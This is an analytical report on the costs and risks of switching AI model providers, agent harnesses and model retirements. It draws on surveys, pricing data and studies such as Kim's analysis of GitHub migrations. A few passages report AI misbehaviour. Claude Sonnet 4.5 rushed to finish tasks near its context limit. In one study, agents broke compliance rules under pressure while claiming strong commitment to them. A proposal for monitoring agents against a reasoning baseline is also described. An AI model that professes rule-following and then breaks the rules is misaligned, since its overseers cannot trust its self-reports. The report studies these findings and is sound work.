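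The two surveys are hard to reconcile on timing. Most executives in Zapier's survey expected to need less than a month, whereas 56 per cent of those in IBM's said moving core AI systems and applications to another vendor would take at least six months. Part of the gap must come from what the executives had in mind. "AI vendor" could mean a subscription to a chat assistant, but a core system includes its data, which IBM's respondents thought would take 145 days to move on average. IBM also surveyed mostly large, complex companies. VentureBeat's survey is the better guide to what it takes to change one model in one application, because it asked people about exactly that after they had done it.

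Executives may also know too little to judge a hypothetical switch. Only 9 per cent of IBM's respondents claimed an excellent understanding of what their AI depends on. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 27 per cent of the technical staff and consultants surveyed could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

### Several suppliers as a hedge

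Sources disagree about why organisations use several AI suppliers. The median company in VentureBeat's data runs three platforms for coordinating agents. In *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, Plumb (2026) interprets this as a deliberate precaution by companies that don't fully trust any single vendor. The IBM Institute for Business Value's analysis found that its respondents had several AI vendors mainly because different parts of the organisation had made their own choices. Rules that vary between countries were the next most important reason, and the deliberate wish to reduce risk came last.

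The reason matters because a second supplier that an organisation didn't choose as a backup offers little protection if it has to drop the first. If the insurer's marketing department uses Gemini and its claims department uses Claude, nobody has tested Gemini on claims for burst pipes. The insurer has avoided a contract negotiation and perhaps a security review, which were the smaller parts of S in the earlier table. To drop a provider in an afternoon, it would have to keep a second model tested and ready for the same task.

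Marshall's figures also show that companies with an agent platform don't always use it as their main one. Of the 45 companies that had Anthropic's platform, only 17 used it as their main one, compared with 52 of the 75 that had OpenAI's.

Keeping a second AI vendor ready costs money every month. In IBM's survey, 72 per cent of executives said they would accept a 20 per cent increase in costs to keep several AI vendors. If the insurer spends 8,000 a month on its model, a 20 per cent increase is 1,600 a month, or 19,200 a year. If having a second model ready cut the cost of changing provider from 60,000 to 20,000, it would pay for itself only if the insurer switched at least once every two years or so. The second model might still be worth having as protection against outages. In the same survey, 81 per cent said that losing their main AI vendor for seven days would have a severe or critical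 effect.

### Market shares in a growing market

Menlo's own survey from mid-2025 suggests that the shifts in market share involved much less switching than they seem to. BigDATAwire reports that only 11 per cent of teams had changed provider in the previous year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider and 23 per cent had done neither. About one in seven of the teams that changed models therefore went to a competitor. When giving reasons for the move, 61 per cent of these teams named performance and 36 per cent named price, according to heise's *Changing of the guard*.

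Shares can move this far with little switching because the market is growing so quickly. Menlo estimated that companies' spending on language models rose from $3.5 billion in November 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025. If OpenAI's shares of 34 and 25 per cent apply to those totals, its income from companies rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion, an increase of about three-quarters, while its share fell by a quarter. Google's sales may also have grown as its share fell to 9 per cent. Total corporate spending on using AI grew 5.4 times over that year, and if API spending grew at the same rate, Google's part of it more than doubled.

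Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, followed a similar pattern. Taboga's estimates below, in trillions of tokens a week, separate the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose weights are not released, from all other models.

| Week beginning | Closed models of the four US developers | Everything else | The four developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
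| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

In the first half of 2026 the four developers' share fell by almost two-thirds, even though their traffic nearly tripled. Customers may have moved some old work to cheaper models, as Lindy did, but most of the change must have come from new work. New work has no switching cost because nobody has tuned anything for it yet, so an organisation can send all its new projects to another provider without moving any old ones.

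Wang and colleagues at a16z found that three-quarters of Anthropic's customers were running one of its two newest models, but many of OpenAI's were still on older ones, often because they had adopted them early and the models "work well enough". They also say that switching costs are rising. That may be true, but customers keeping an old model that works well enough is weak evidence for it, because a company that is content with its model has no reason to switch even if switching is free.

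The share figures are uncertain. Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, found Anthropic well ahead. In January 2026 a survey by the venture firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI at about 56 per cent of large companies' spending. The difference may not be due to investor bias. For example, Wang and colleagues at a16z left out AI coding start-ups, and coding is where Anthropic is strongest. Still, the two surveys disagree so widely that it is unwise to infer much about switching from either.

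### Why customers pay more for closed models

Prices could be better evidence than opinions, because a customer who pays more than necessary must have a reason. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when closed models handled about 80 per cent of the traffic. They cost about eight times as much as open-weight models on average ($1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23), although the open-weight models performed about 90 per cent as well. In Menlo's 2026 figures, open models had 19 per cent of corporate usage but 4 per cent of spending, which implies that each unit of closed-model use cost more than five times as much.

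Taboga attributes the premium to reliability, integration and the wish to avoid migration costs, but the price alone cannot separate these. Suppose the insurer pays 8,000 a month for a closed model when an open-weight one would cost 1,000. If the cheaper model would make extra mistakes costing 7,500 a month, the insurer would stay even if switching were free. If instead the two models are equally good but the insurer plans to scrap its claims system in eight months, switching would save 56,000 and cost 60,000, so the insurer would stay only because of the switching cost.

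The price of a token is also a poor measure of the price of a task. Output from Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, costs half as much per token as output from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Kimi K3 writes at greater length than most models, and running a standard set of tests on it costs only 29 per cent less. It is also about half as fast. A bank or hospital may also be paying for things that tests don't measure, such as a supplier that accepts legal liability and documents how it handles data, and it gets neither of these by downloading the weights.

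OpenRouter is not well suited to measuring switching costs, because its customers already have a gateway that makes it easy to change suppliers. A better measure would compare new customers with existing ones. New customers have nothing to migrate, so any premium they pay must be for quality, reliability or trust. If existing customers with similar work accept a larger premium before they leave, the difference is a fair estimate of the switching cost.

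### Companies that never tried

All the reports of how difficult switching was come from organisations that chose to switch, and those are likely to be the ones for which it was cheap. For example, suppose two insurers would each gain 4,000 a month for two years, or 96,000 in total, from a new model, but switching would cost one of them 20,000 and the other 200,000. Only the first would switch, so the average cost in a survey of completed switches would be 20,000, while the average across both insurers would be 110,000.

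There may also be a bias in the other direction, because people who have just spent two months on a migration are probably keener to answer questions about it than people who changed a setting and forgot about it. Many of the 53 per cent who didn't report a swap to VentureBeat may have had no reason to make one. To tell which of those companies were satisfied and which were locked in, someone would have to ask them what better offer they had turned down, and why.

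IBM asked all its respondents, and 57 per cent said that replacing a core model would require significant decoupling or a complete rebuild. This is the best available hint that companies that keep their models face higher switching costs than those that change them. But the figure is a forecast by executives, few of whom claim to understand their dependencies well.

A few weeks of engineering is a reasonable estimate for an ordinary application whose owner chooses to replace one language model with another. That much work is too little to stop a company from switching to a much better offer that it expects to use for a year or two, but enough to deter it from switching to a slightly better one, especially when another model will be out in three months. The estimate does not apply to replacing a language model with a different kind of component, because the surveys cover only swaps between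 similar AI models or platforms.

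## Are AI agents harder to move than single model calls?

Most of the migrations described so far involved a model that answers one request at a time. An agent carries out a task over many steps, calling tools and acting on other systems. Suppose the insurer turns its claims assistant into an agent that looks up the policy, compares the plumber's invoice with a price list, emails the customer for a missing photograph and pays claims below 500 without waiting for a handler.

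A slightly worse model can do more damage in an agent than in a single call because errors accumulate across steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole run succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent a step, that falls to about 82 per cent. These figures assume that one failed step ruins the run, but agents often repair their own mistakes, so the real loss should be smaller.

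The insurer also accumulates more around an agent than around a single call:

| What builds up | Who owns it | Can it leave a hosted platform? | Does it work with another model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool connectors | The insurer, if it wrote them | Yes, as code | Usually |
| Permissions | The insurer sets them | Partly; stored passwords can't be read back | Yes, once rewritten |
| Stored memory | The insurer | Yes, as text | Depends on the format |
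| Run logs | The insurer, though the provider holds them | Yes, through the API | As a record, but not as a standard for normal behaviour |
| Approval rules | The insurer | Only by rewriting them | Yes, after testing |
| Evaluation sets | The insurer | Yes, if copied out in time | Yes |
| Staff habits | The staff | There is no file to export | Partly |

Evaluation sets are the most portable item, provided the customer has its own copy. OpenAI's Evals platform let customers store and run tests. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would make existing tests read-only on 31 October and close the platform on 30 November. A customer that kept its own copy of its test cases would have lost only the software that ran them.

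Passwords and access tokens are deliberately hard to move. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes them as write-only, meaning they can't be read back once stored, and OpenAI doesn't return them either. This is good security, but the insurer would have to enter or reissue every one at a new provider.

Approval rules are riskier to move, because a bad translation can appear to work. OpenAI (2026) published a guide in May 2026 for customers switching from Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, to its own. In the guide's example, a flight-booking assistant, the functions that search for flights and check travel policy keep their logic and need only a new wrapper. Safety controls need more thought. In Anthropic's kit, a callback (code that runs when the agent is about to use a tool) can block the action. OpenAI's callbacks mainly report what is happening, and blocking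 is handled by separate guardrails and approvals. A programmer who replaced each Anthropic callback with an OpenAI callback could therefore end up with a system that records an improper payment without stopping it.

### Hosted, customer-owned and self-hosted agents

Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service in which Anthropic runs the agent's harness and stores its conversation history, files and outputs on Anthropic's servers. The service supports only Claude models. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes a similar service, in public beta since September, built on the harness from its coding agent Codex. Both companies let customers run the agent's commands on their own machines, but the harness and the session history stay with the provider. Neither service qualifies for its provider's zero-retention option. The United States is the only country where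 OpenAI can guarantee to keep its service's data. Anthropic's service is not eligible for the agreement that American hospitals need before sharing patient data.

Customers can instead run the harness themselves and rent only the model. OpenAI offers an Agents SDK for this. It runs inside the customer's application and can use the customer's storage. In a fully self-hosted design, the customer also runs an open-weight model.

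| | Hosted on a provider's platform | Own harness, rented model | Fully self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the harness | Provider | Customer | Customer |
| Where memory and logs are | Provider's servers | Customer's storage | Customer's storage |
| What a change of provider involves | New harness, permissions, approvals, credentials, prompts and tests; memory to move | New prompts and tests; memory to check | The same, for a newly downloaded model, and perhaps new hardware |
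| Insurer's extra work for the agent | 50 days (25,000) | 25 days (12,500) | 25 days (12,500) |
| Cost between changes | Usage fees | Usage fees and upkeep of the harness | Upkeep, hardware and people to run it |

The working days are assumptions, and their cost is added to the 60,000 that the insurer would pay to change provider without an agent. In the hosted design, the insurer would spend 5 days on connectors and credentials, 15 on permissions and approvals, 10 on memory and 20 on testing whole runs. With its own harness, it would spend 5 days checking memory and the same 20 on testing, saving 12,500 per change of provider. If upkeep of the harness takes 30 days a year, at a cost of 15,000, the insurer would have to change provider more than once a year to save money. Protection against a sudden forced exit is a stronger reason to own the harness.

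The main argument for renting a harness is that the provider maintains it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rushed to finish a task as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in. Anthropic added resets to its harness to prevent this, but Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, so the resets became useless overhead. A customer with its own harness would have had to discover this for itself. Renting makes a customer less dependent on a particular model version, because the provider adjusts the harness to each new model, but more dependent on the provider.

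Customers who rent also risk the platform being shut down. OpenAI launched Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents, in October 2025 (*Introducing AgentKit*, 2025). It gave notice in June 2026 and shut the tool down on 30 November, less than 14 months after the launch. It had already closed its older Assistants API in August. *Migrate from Agent Builder* tells customers who saved their workflow as code to run it with OpenAI's Agents SDK. Anyone without an export has to rebuild from notes and tests. Customers can instead choose OpenAI's ready-made workspace agents, but the guide warns that workflows built on strict rules may not carry over faithfully. That warning applies to the insurer's rule about payments above 500.

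### What open protocols standardise

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format that lets a harness discover and call tools. Without a standard, the insurer's eight internal systems and three harnesses could need 8 × 3 = 24 connectors. With MCP, each system needs one server and each harness needs one client, for a total of 8 + 3 = 11. The harness makers usually supply the clients, so the insurer writes only the eight servers. To use a server with OpenAI's Agents API, the insurer gives the server's name and address. A related protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets one agent discover what another can do and hand it a task, even if different companies built them.

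Neither protocol now belongs to a single model provider. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, and in December 2025 gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. MCP is built into both companies' hosted platforms, but their platform overviews don't mention A2A.

MCP makes it easier to move connectors, which was part of the insurer's five-day job. It doesn't set which payments need approval, transfer memory or reissue passwords. It also can't make a new model choose the right tool. If the model calls the payment tool before checking the policy, MCP will still deliver the call.

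### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act reduces contractual lock-in. Since 12 September 2025, customers in the EU have been able to leave a covered service on two months' notice or less, even in the middle of a subscription (Mishcon de Reya, *EU Data Act*, 2025). This right also applies to older contracts (DLA Piper, 2025). From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for the switch itself, including the transfer of data out. Until then they may bill only their direct costs.

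A provider will still be able to charge an early termination penalty if it disclosed this before the customer signed. According to cloudmagazin (2026), it can also charge for help beyond the legal minimum and for data transfers by customers who use several clouds permanently. An institution that keeps a second provider ready may therefore keep paying transfer fees that an institution switching once would avoid.

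The EU Data Act covers "data processing services", which include rented infrastructure, platforms and some software. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 Questions About the EU Data Act* quotes the definition, which requires on-demand access to a "shared pool of configurable, scalable, and elastic computing resources", and notes that the European Commission does not consider all rented software covered. A hosted agent platform seems to fit, because the customer rents storage and computing that the provider sets up on request. A bare model API is harder to classify, because the computing behind it is shared and elastic but the customer receives text and configures very little. The definition names neither service, so regulators or courts may have to decide.

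The effect would be modest in either case. Leaving the contract accounted for 6,000 of the insurer's 60,000 switching cost, and most of that 6,000 was a lost discount, which the Act doesn't restore. The old provider must also help with the move by supplying information, technical support and, where appropriate, tools. But it doesn't have to rebuild the service at the new provider (Faegre Drinker, 2025), and rebuilding and retesting make up most of the cost.

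### The same agent with a different model

An agent can behave differently after an institution changes its model, even if every file moves with it. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* with three open-weight models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agent's files contained a description of a rule-abiding office assistant and three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners, and were the same for all three models. Each model first described how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose an action in a scenario from one of 12 regulated fields, and chose again after someone challenged its decision. The 96 cases varied in field, type of pressure and strength of the instruction to comply. The test took 5,760 runs, because each model faced every case five times in each of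 four conditions: with the files, with the same files in a fresh session, without them, and with an added note telling it to stay the same after a change of model.

After the challenge, Gemma complied with the rules in 97.1 per cent of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5 and GLM in 93.8. Restarting the same model changed its rate by less than one point. Compliance fell by 3.3 points when GLM replaced Gemma and by 2.5 when DeepSeek did. GLM and DeepSeek differed by 0.7 points, which is within the noise. A company that moved from Gemma to GLM would see rule-breaking more than double, from 2.9 per cent of runs to 6.2.

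The files also helped some models more than others, raising Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but making no clear difference to GLM or DeepSeek. The note about staying the same made no clear difference to any of the three. When the models were asked about their intentions, their answers expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, including those in which they later broke them, so the answers did not help predict compliance.

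The experiment is a fairly undemanding test of an agent. The models picked from a list of options and didn't call tools, and the 96 cases came from only 12 scenarios. The evidence for the difference between Gemma and DeepSeek is weak, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.1 to 5.3 points and no correction for multiple comparisons. Averages can also hide changes, since GLM and DeepSeek could break the rules in quite different cases and still differ by 0.7 points overall. Xu and Wu similarly found regressions even though the average rose. Kang and colleagues also wrote the memories themselves, while a working agent's memories come from the model it used before the switch.

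Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, studied memories that models had written. They gave two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 48 invented histories with 160 questions about each. When the models saved what they had read as free-form notes, the result depended on the direction of the move:

| Who answers | With its own notes | With the other model's notes |
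|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 47.2% correct | 33.9% |
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |

Llama's notes left out more facts, which a model reading them could not recover. Rewriting the notes never brought a new model back to 90 per cent of the score it achieved with its own notes. Rebuilding them from the original history did so in 34 of 48 cases when Qwen rebuilt them, at a median cost of about $0.76 each, but Llama ran out of output space every time. When the models filled in a fixed form with one field for each kind of fact, changing which model filled it in altered accuracy by about a tenth of a point. Goyal and Ray had designed the form to fit the test, so real records would probably transfer less well.

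For the insurer, this means keeping the original claim files and storing facts such as the excess in named fields. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memories as text files that customers can read and export, but those files lack any facts the old model didn't record, which makes switching harder.

Run logs have a similar weakness. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes monitoring an agent by comparing its reasoning with a baseline recorded when the agent was validated. A new model may reason differently without doing anything wrong, so the paper proposes suspending the agent after a version change until it passes validation again. The insurer would need people to handle the small payments in the meantime.

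### Has lock-in moved to the harness?

Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, compares AI developers with Oracle. Any database can run standard SQL, but Oracle also offered PL/SQL, a language for business logic that ran only on Oracle databases. Companies that wanted to leave had to rewrite decades of code. Messer argues that models are becoming interchangeable, so AI developers will try to keep customers through the software around the models.

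The comparison fits a hosted agent's approval rules and session history better than its tools, most of which carried over in the move described in OpenAI's guide. The guide also shows that a competitor has an incentive to make leaving easier. The harness need not be proprietary, either. OpenAI publishes the code of its Codex harness, and in *When Agents Fail* (2026), Qwen had its best task outcomes with that harness.

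A harness can still suit one model much better than another. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, paired five models with four harnesses on three sets of tasks, and added Anthropic's and OpenAI's own harnesses with their own models. On 63 hard command-line tasks, the number solved depended heavily on the pairing:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
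| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |

A company running Claude in OpenHands would solve five fewer tasks if it changed only the model, and two more if it also changed the harness to PI. Differences that small could be luck, since each task counted once, but the 19-task gap between the models in PI is too large for that. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 a task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek's harness, where it solved fewer tasks.

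The causes were often mundane. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs hung on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra does well in PI because it usually sets its own time limits. OpenHands stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action, which ended 55 runs. Kimi K3 accounted for 48 of them because it kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. A company could fix either problem in a harness it owns, but on a hosted platform it has to wait for the provider.

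The harness sold by a model's developer isn't always the best one for that model. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of the three sets of tasks, but Codex always trailed the best harness for GPT-6 Astra, by 2 to 5 points.

Tuning a harness for one model usually helps others. *MemoHarness* (2026) tuned one on GPT-5.3-Codex and used it unchanged with six other models, which all improved by 4 to 23 points. In *Harness^2* (2026), a harness refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash improved three other models, though two of them gained less than 3 points on coding. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness tuned on GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score by 3.8 points but lowered its score on one software project by 10.5. These experiments compare a harness tuned for another model with an untuned one, so they don't measure how much better a harness tuned for the new model would have been.

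Messer's warning therefore applies mainly to institutions that let a provider host the harness and hold the only copy of their rules and history. An institution that owns its harness can keep most of its work when it changes models. It still has to retest whole runs, which took 20 of the insurer's 25 extra days, even when it only moves to a new version from the same provider.

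## What happens when a provider retires a model?

An insurer that rents its model can't put off that retesting forever, because the provider will eventually stop serving the old version. Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be retired, and retirement is the date after which the provider stops serving it and requests fail. Programmers can keep an old software library running for years because they have a copy, but a customer has no copy of a rented model.

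The rules on notice differ a good deal between OpenAI, Anthropic (in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*) and Google Cloud:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | At least 6 months | At least 60 days | Date announced once the next stable version is out |
| Special cases | 3 months for specialised variants and image models, about 2 weeks for previews | Cloud partners may set other dates | At least 2 weeks for previews |
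| Assurance given at release | None | A date before which the model won't retire, usually a year away | An earliest possible date, a year away for Gemini 2.0 |

Anthropic now gives customers less notice before it retires a model. Customers of Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus had about six months in 2025, but every notice period since December 2025 has been between 60 and 62 days. Anthropic also gave 60 days' notice for Claude 1, which it attributed to that model's limited use in an older copy of its *Model Deprecations*. It now gives the same notice for its main models. When Anthropic releases a model, it guarantees that the model will be available until a certain date, which helps early adopters most. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its guaranteed date on 15 October 2026 and is still on sale, so anyone who adopts it today could have to stop using it in two months.

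OpenAI offers the longest notice but doesn't always give it. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the API on 14 January 2027, three months later. Its rule allows less than six months' notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI cited neither. One customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

Google sometimes changes its retirement dates. Its cloud documentation no longer says that a stable model typically comes with a retirement date. Google postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and Google Cloud later changed the date for three Gemini 2.5 models to 16 October. It gave nine weeks' notice for its Imagen 4 image models, according to the copy of Google's announcements kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026). In the forum thread *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also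 applying to Vertex API calls?*, a customer who was about to launch an application on Gemini 2.0 Flash found that the model had two months left.

Providers also retire models sooner than they used to. According to the independent tracker endoflife.date, GPT-4 lasted 43 months, while GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months when OpenAI retires it on 11 December 2026. A routine upgrade costs the imagined insurer 25,000, so upgrading every 16 months would cost it about 1,600 a month, even if it stays with the same provider.

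### The shutdowns of August and October 2026

OpenAI gave its longest notice to users of the Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants. It released a replacement, the Responses API, in March 2025, gave formal notice that August and, as OpenAI's *Changelog* confirms, shut the old service down on 26 August 2026. Customers had to rewrite their code for a different interface, not just change the model name. A few still seem to have missed the date. In October, someone asked on the forum how to find old assistant prompts.

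The shutdown of 23 October 2026, which OpenAI announced six months ahead on 22 April, covered many more models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the first version of GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini. It also covered customers' fine-tuned versions of several of these. According to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company's email wrongly listed an embedding model that was staying and a model that OpenAI had already switched off in March.

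Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era*, for the Brazilian magazine BIT, that the shutdown went ahead on the scheduled day. Nobody seems to have counted the applications that broke. The best guide to what probably happened is a study of earlier retirements.

### How late do applications move?

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for commits that moved an application off a model being retired. A commit is a saved change with a short message describing it. Kim searched for model names combined with words such as "deprecated" and "migrate", and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to a retirement listed on the three developers' official pages. In 3,933 of those cases, the model had been retired by the time of the study, so Kim could tell from the commit's date whether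 the programmer had switched in time.

Of the 3,933 commits that matched the keyword search, 72 per cent came after the shutdown. But keyword searches pick up a lot of irrelevant material, so two graduate researchers independently read a sample of 300. Their labels agreed closely. They judged only 62 per cent of the sample to be real moves away from the retired model. The rest updated lists of models, moved an application to the retired model, or just mentioned it.

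The raw figure of 72 per cent for the share of matches that came after the shutdown is too low, because false matches were more common before it. Suppose that 70 per cent of the late matches are real but only 40 per cent of the early ones. Of every 100 matches, about 50 late ones (72 × 0.7) and 11 early ones (28 × 0.4) would then be real, and the late share would be 82 per cent. Kim weighted each group by its measured share of real moves and also got 82 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 79 to 84.

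Kim's summary goes too far in describing these late migrations as made after the application had started failing. The two researchers classified the real late migrations and found that 40 per cent were repairs, 45 per cent were planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14 per cent tidied up lists. Multiplying 82 per cent by 40 per cent suggests that about a third of all migrations were emergency repairs. This estimate is rough because the sample contained equal numbers from each provider. A programmer who stopped using a model in March and deleted its name in July also counts as late.

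The repairs that did happen were slow. The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown, and only 27 per cent of those made after the shutdown came within a month. In 14 of 180 real migrations, the application had failed without anyone noticing, because its code caught the error and returned something plausible. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. An insurer would have the same problem, at much greater expense, if its code approved a standard payment whenever the model failed to reply.

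### Does longer notice help?

After reweighting, 89 per cent of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66 per cent for OpenAI's and 64 per cent for Google's. The figure was 13 per cent for the Assistants API, whose users had a year's notice. Kim estimates that multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 reduces the odds of a late migration by roughly three-quarters. At that rate, tripling Anthropic's notice from 60 days to 180 would reduce its share of late migrations from 89 per cent to about 64 per cent.

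The Assistants API strongly influences that estimate, and the other retirements in Kim's data show a much smaller difference. Before reweighting, about 86 per cent of migrations were late for the five models with 60 to 76 days' notice, compared with about 78 per cent for the five with 179 to 234 days. Even with six months' notice, 97 per cent of migrations from GPT-4's vision preview were late. The Assistants API also differs because leaving it required a rewrite, which people may plan more carefully than a change of model name. A firm year of notice may well reduce late migrations, but Kim has only one example of it.

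In the week after each of three Claude retirements, Kim found 25 times the usual number of fixes. Google had postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Kim found no rush of changes before it and no surge in fixes afterward. Kim can't tell whether this is because Google switched the model off gradually or because the projects in the sample didn't depend on it much.

Retirement warnings can reach the wrong person. Providers email the account using the model, which may belong to a contractor who has left. Anthropic tells customers who buy through a cloud platform not to rely on an email. Other users, such as people who build automations on Make's platform, never chose a model in code. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned them that any automation using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. By June 2026 a customer had asked OpenAI to publish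 retirement dates through the API, where software could check them, and OpenAI now does.

Programmers didn't act earlier after experiencing a retirement. Kim found 85 projects that had been through two or more, and 73 per cent of their migrations were late, both at the first retirement and at later ones. Repairs did get faster, with the median time falling from 45 days to 22.

Much of this may not carry over to an insurer or a government department. Kim's sample is open-source code, much of which nobody is paid to maintain. A company with a contract, an account manager and a compliance officer should do better, as Verint did when it replaced Claude 3 Haiku. Kim found no link between a project's popularity and when it migrated, but a popular project is not a company's production system. On the other hand, the study leaves out projects that never migrated. For large institutions, 82 per cent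 is probably too high, though nobody has the equivalent figure for private code.

### How much code changes

Most migrations in the study were small:

| Type of application | Migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents or tool calls | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Document retrieval | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned models | 62 | 14 | 693 |

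The top row clearly differs from the others, but the order of the lower three is less certain. Among the migrations the researchers checked by hand, the three heavier types each changed 8 or 9 files and added between 224 and 411 lines. Some of those lines may belong to other work the programmer saved at the same time.

Counting lines of code leaves out testing, which was the largest item in the insurer's routine upgrade. Few of Kim's programmers seem to have done any. Only 4.5 per cent of the commit messages mention an evaluation or a regression test, and 8 per cent of the commits change a prompt. Six added lines can get an application running again without its owner knowing whether the answers are still right. Xu and Wu found regressions even where averages rose, so some of these applications probably got worse without anyone noticing.

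Kim also says that an existing abstraction layer, such as a gateway, makes the fix smaller, but in the same paper's data, projects that already had one made larger changes. They changed a median of 4 files and added 20 lines, compared with 2 files and 8 lines for projects without one. This doesn't mean that gateways make migration harder, since larger applications are more likely to have one. A fair test would compare applications of the same type and size. It would also need a better way to find gateways, because Kim's automatic rule missed more than half of those that the researchers identified by hand. Migrations were late about as often with a layer (about 70 per cent) as without one (72 per cent).

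### Why do so few customers leave?

Of the migrations whose message named the new model, about 8 per cent went to a different provider. Another 16 per cent added a second provider alongside the first. The 8 per cent figure could be too low, because the search would miss messages that don't name the retired model, such as "replace OpenAI with Gemini". But it fits Menlo Ventures' survey, in which about one in seven of the teams that changed models went to a competitor.

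This is puzzling, because a retirement ought to make leaving more attractive. In the first section's inequality, staying put cost nothing. After a retirement notice the insurer has to pay for a migration whatever it decides. Write S_R for the cost of moving to the rival, S_N for the cost of moving to the provider's own successor, and g for the monthly gain from having the rival's model instead of the successor. Leaving pays if

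g/(1 + r) + g/(1 + r)² + … + g/(1 + r)^T > S_R − S_N

The successor may be close to the old model or very different from it. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, is GPT-6 Luna, which came out in September 2026. Suppose that a jump of that size would cost the insurer 45,000 instead of the usual 25,000. If the rival saves 4,000 a month, the sums without discounting are:

| | No retirement | Retirement, similar successor | Retirement, very different successor |
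|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the rival | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost of staying with the provider | 0 | 25,000 | 45,000 |
| Extra cost of leaving | 60,000 | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Months to recover it | 15 | 8.75 | 3.75 |

An insurer that plans to scrap its claims system in a year had no reason to switch voluntarily, but it should leave the provider in both retirement cases.

One reason few do is that the saving, g, shrinks, because it has to be measured against the successor, whose price the provider sets. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its recommended replacement for GPT-4.1 nano, by 80 per cent. If the successor matches the rival's price and quality, g is zero and even an extra cost of 15,000 exceeds the saving.

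For many of Kim's programmers, S_N was also close to zero. Changing a model name takes minutes, so the retirement barely altered the comparison. A small project that spends a few dollars a month on its model also has little to save by switching providers. Providers make staying easier too. OpenAI lists a replacement beside each retired model, and its coding agent Codex will migrate a customer's project on request.

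Time also matters, because once the model has gone, each extra day spent setting up the rival is a day without a working system. Suppose the rival takes the insurer 20 more working days to set up than the successor, and each day without the claims system costs 1,500. The extra cost of leaving rises from 15,000 to 45,000, which takes more than 11 months to recover. Kim's data give this explanation some support. Programmers who moved before the shutdown changed provider in 13 per cent of cases, and those who moved afterwards in 7 per cent. The first rate is nearly double the second, though Kim treats them as the same and the early group contains more false matches.

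Some customers have no real successor to move to. When OpenAI retired its Sora 2 video models in September 2026, it named no replacement. It is also closing self-service fine-tuning, and existing customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. On 14 January, it will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every fine-tuned version of them. One customer wrote on the forum that the October retirement list "will make me move to Mistral, Chinese or OS stable models" before fine-tuning with OpenAI again. OpenAI has lost most of its advantage over other providers with customers like this.

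### The protests over GPT-4o

The best-known dispute over a retirement involved individual ChatGPT users more than institutions. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users who liked the older model's tone objected, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Nairametrics (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, assured them they would get ample notice before any future retirement. OpenAI (2026) says some subscribers had said they needed more time to move work such as coming up with creative ideas to another model.

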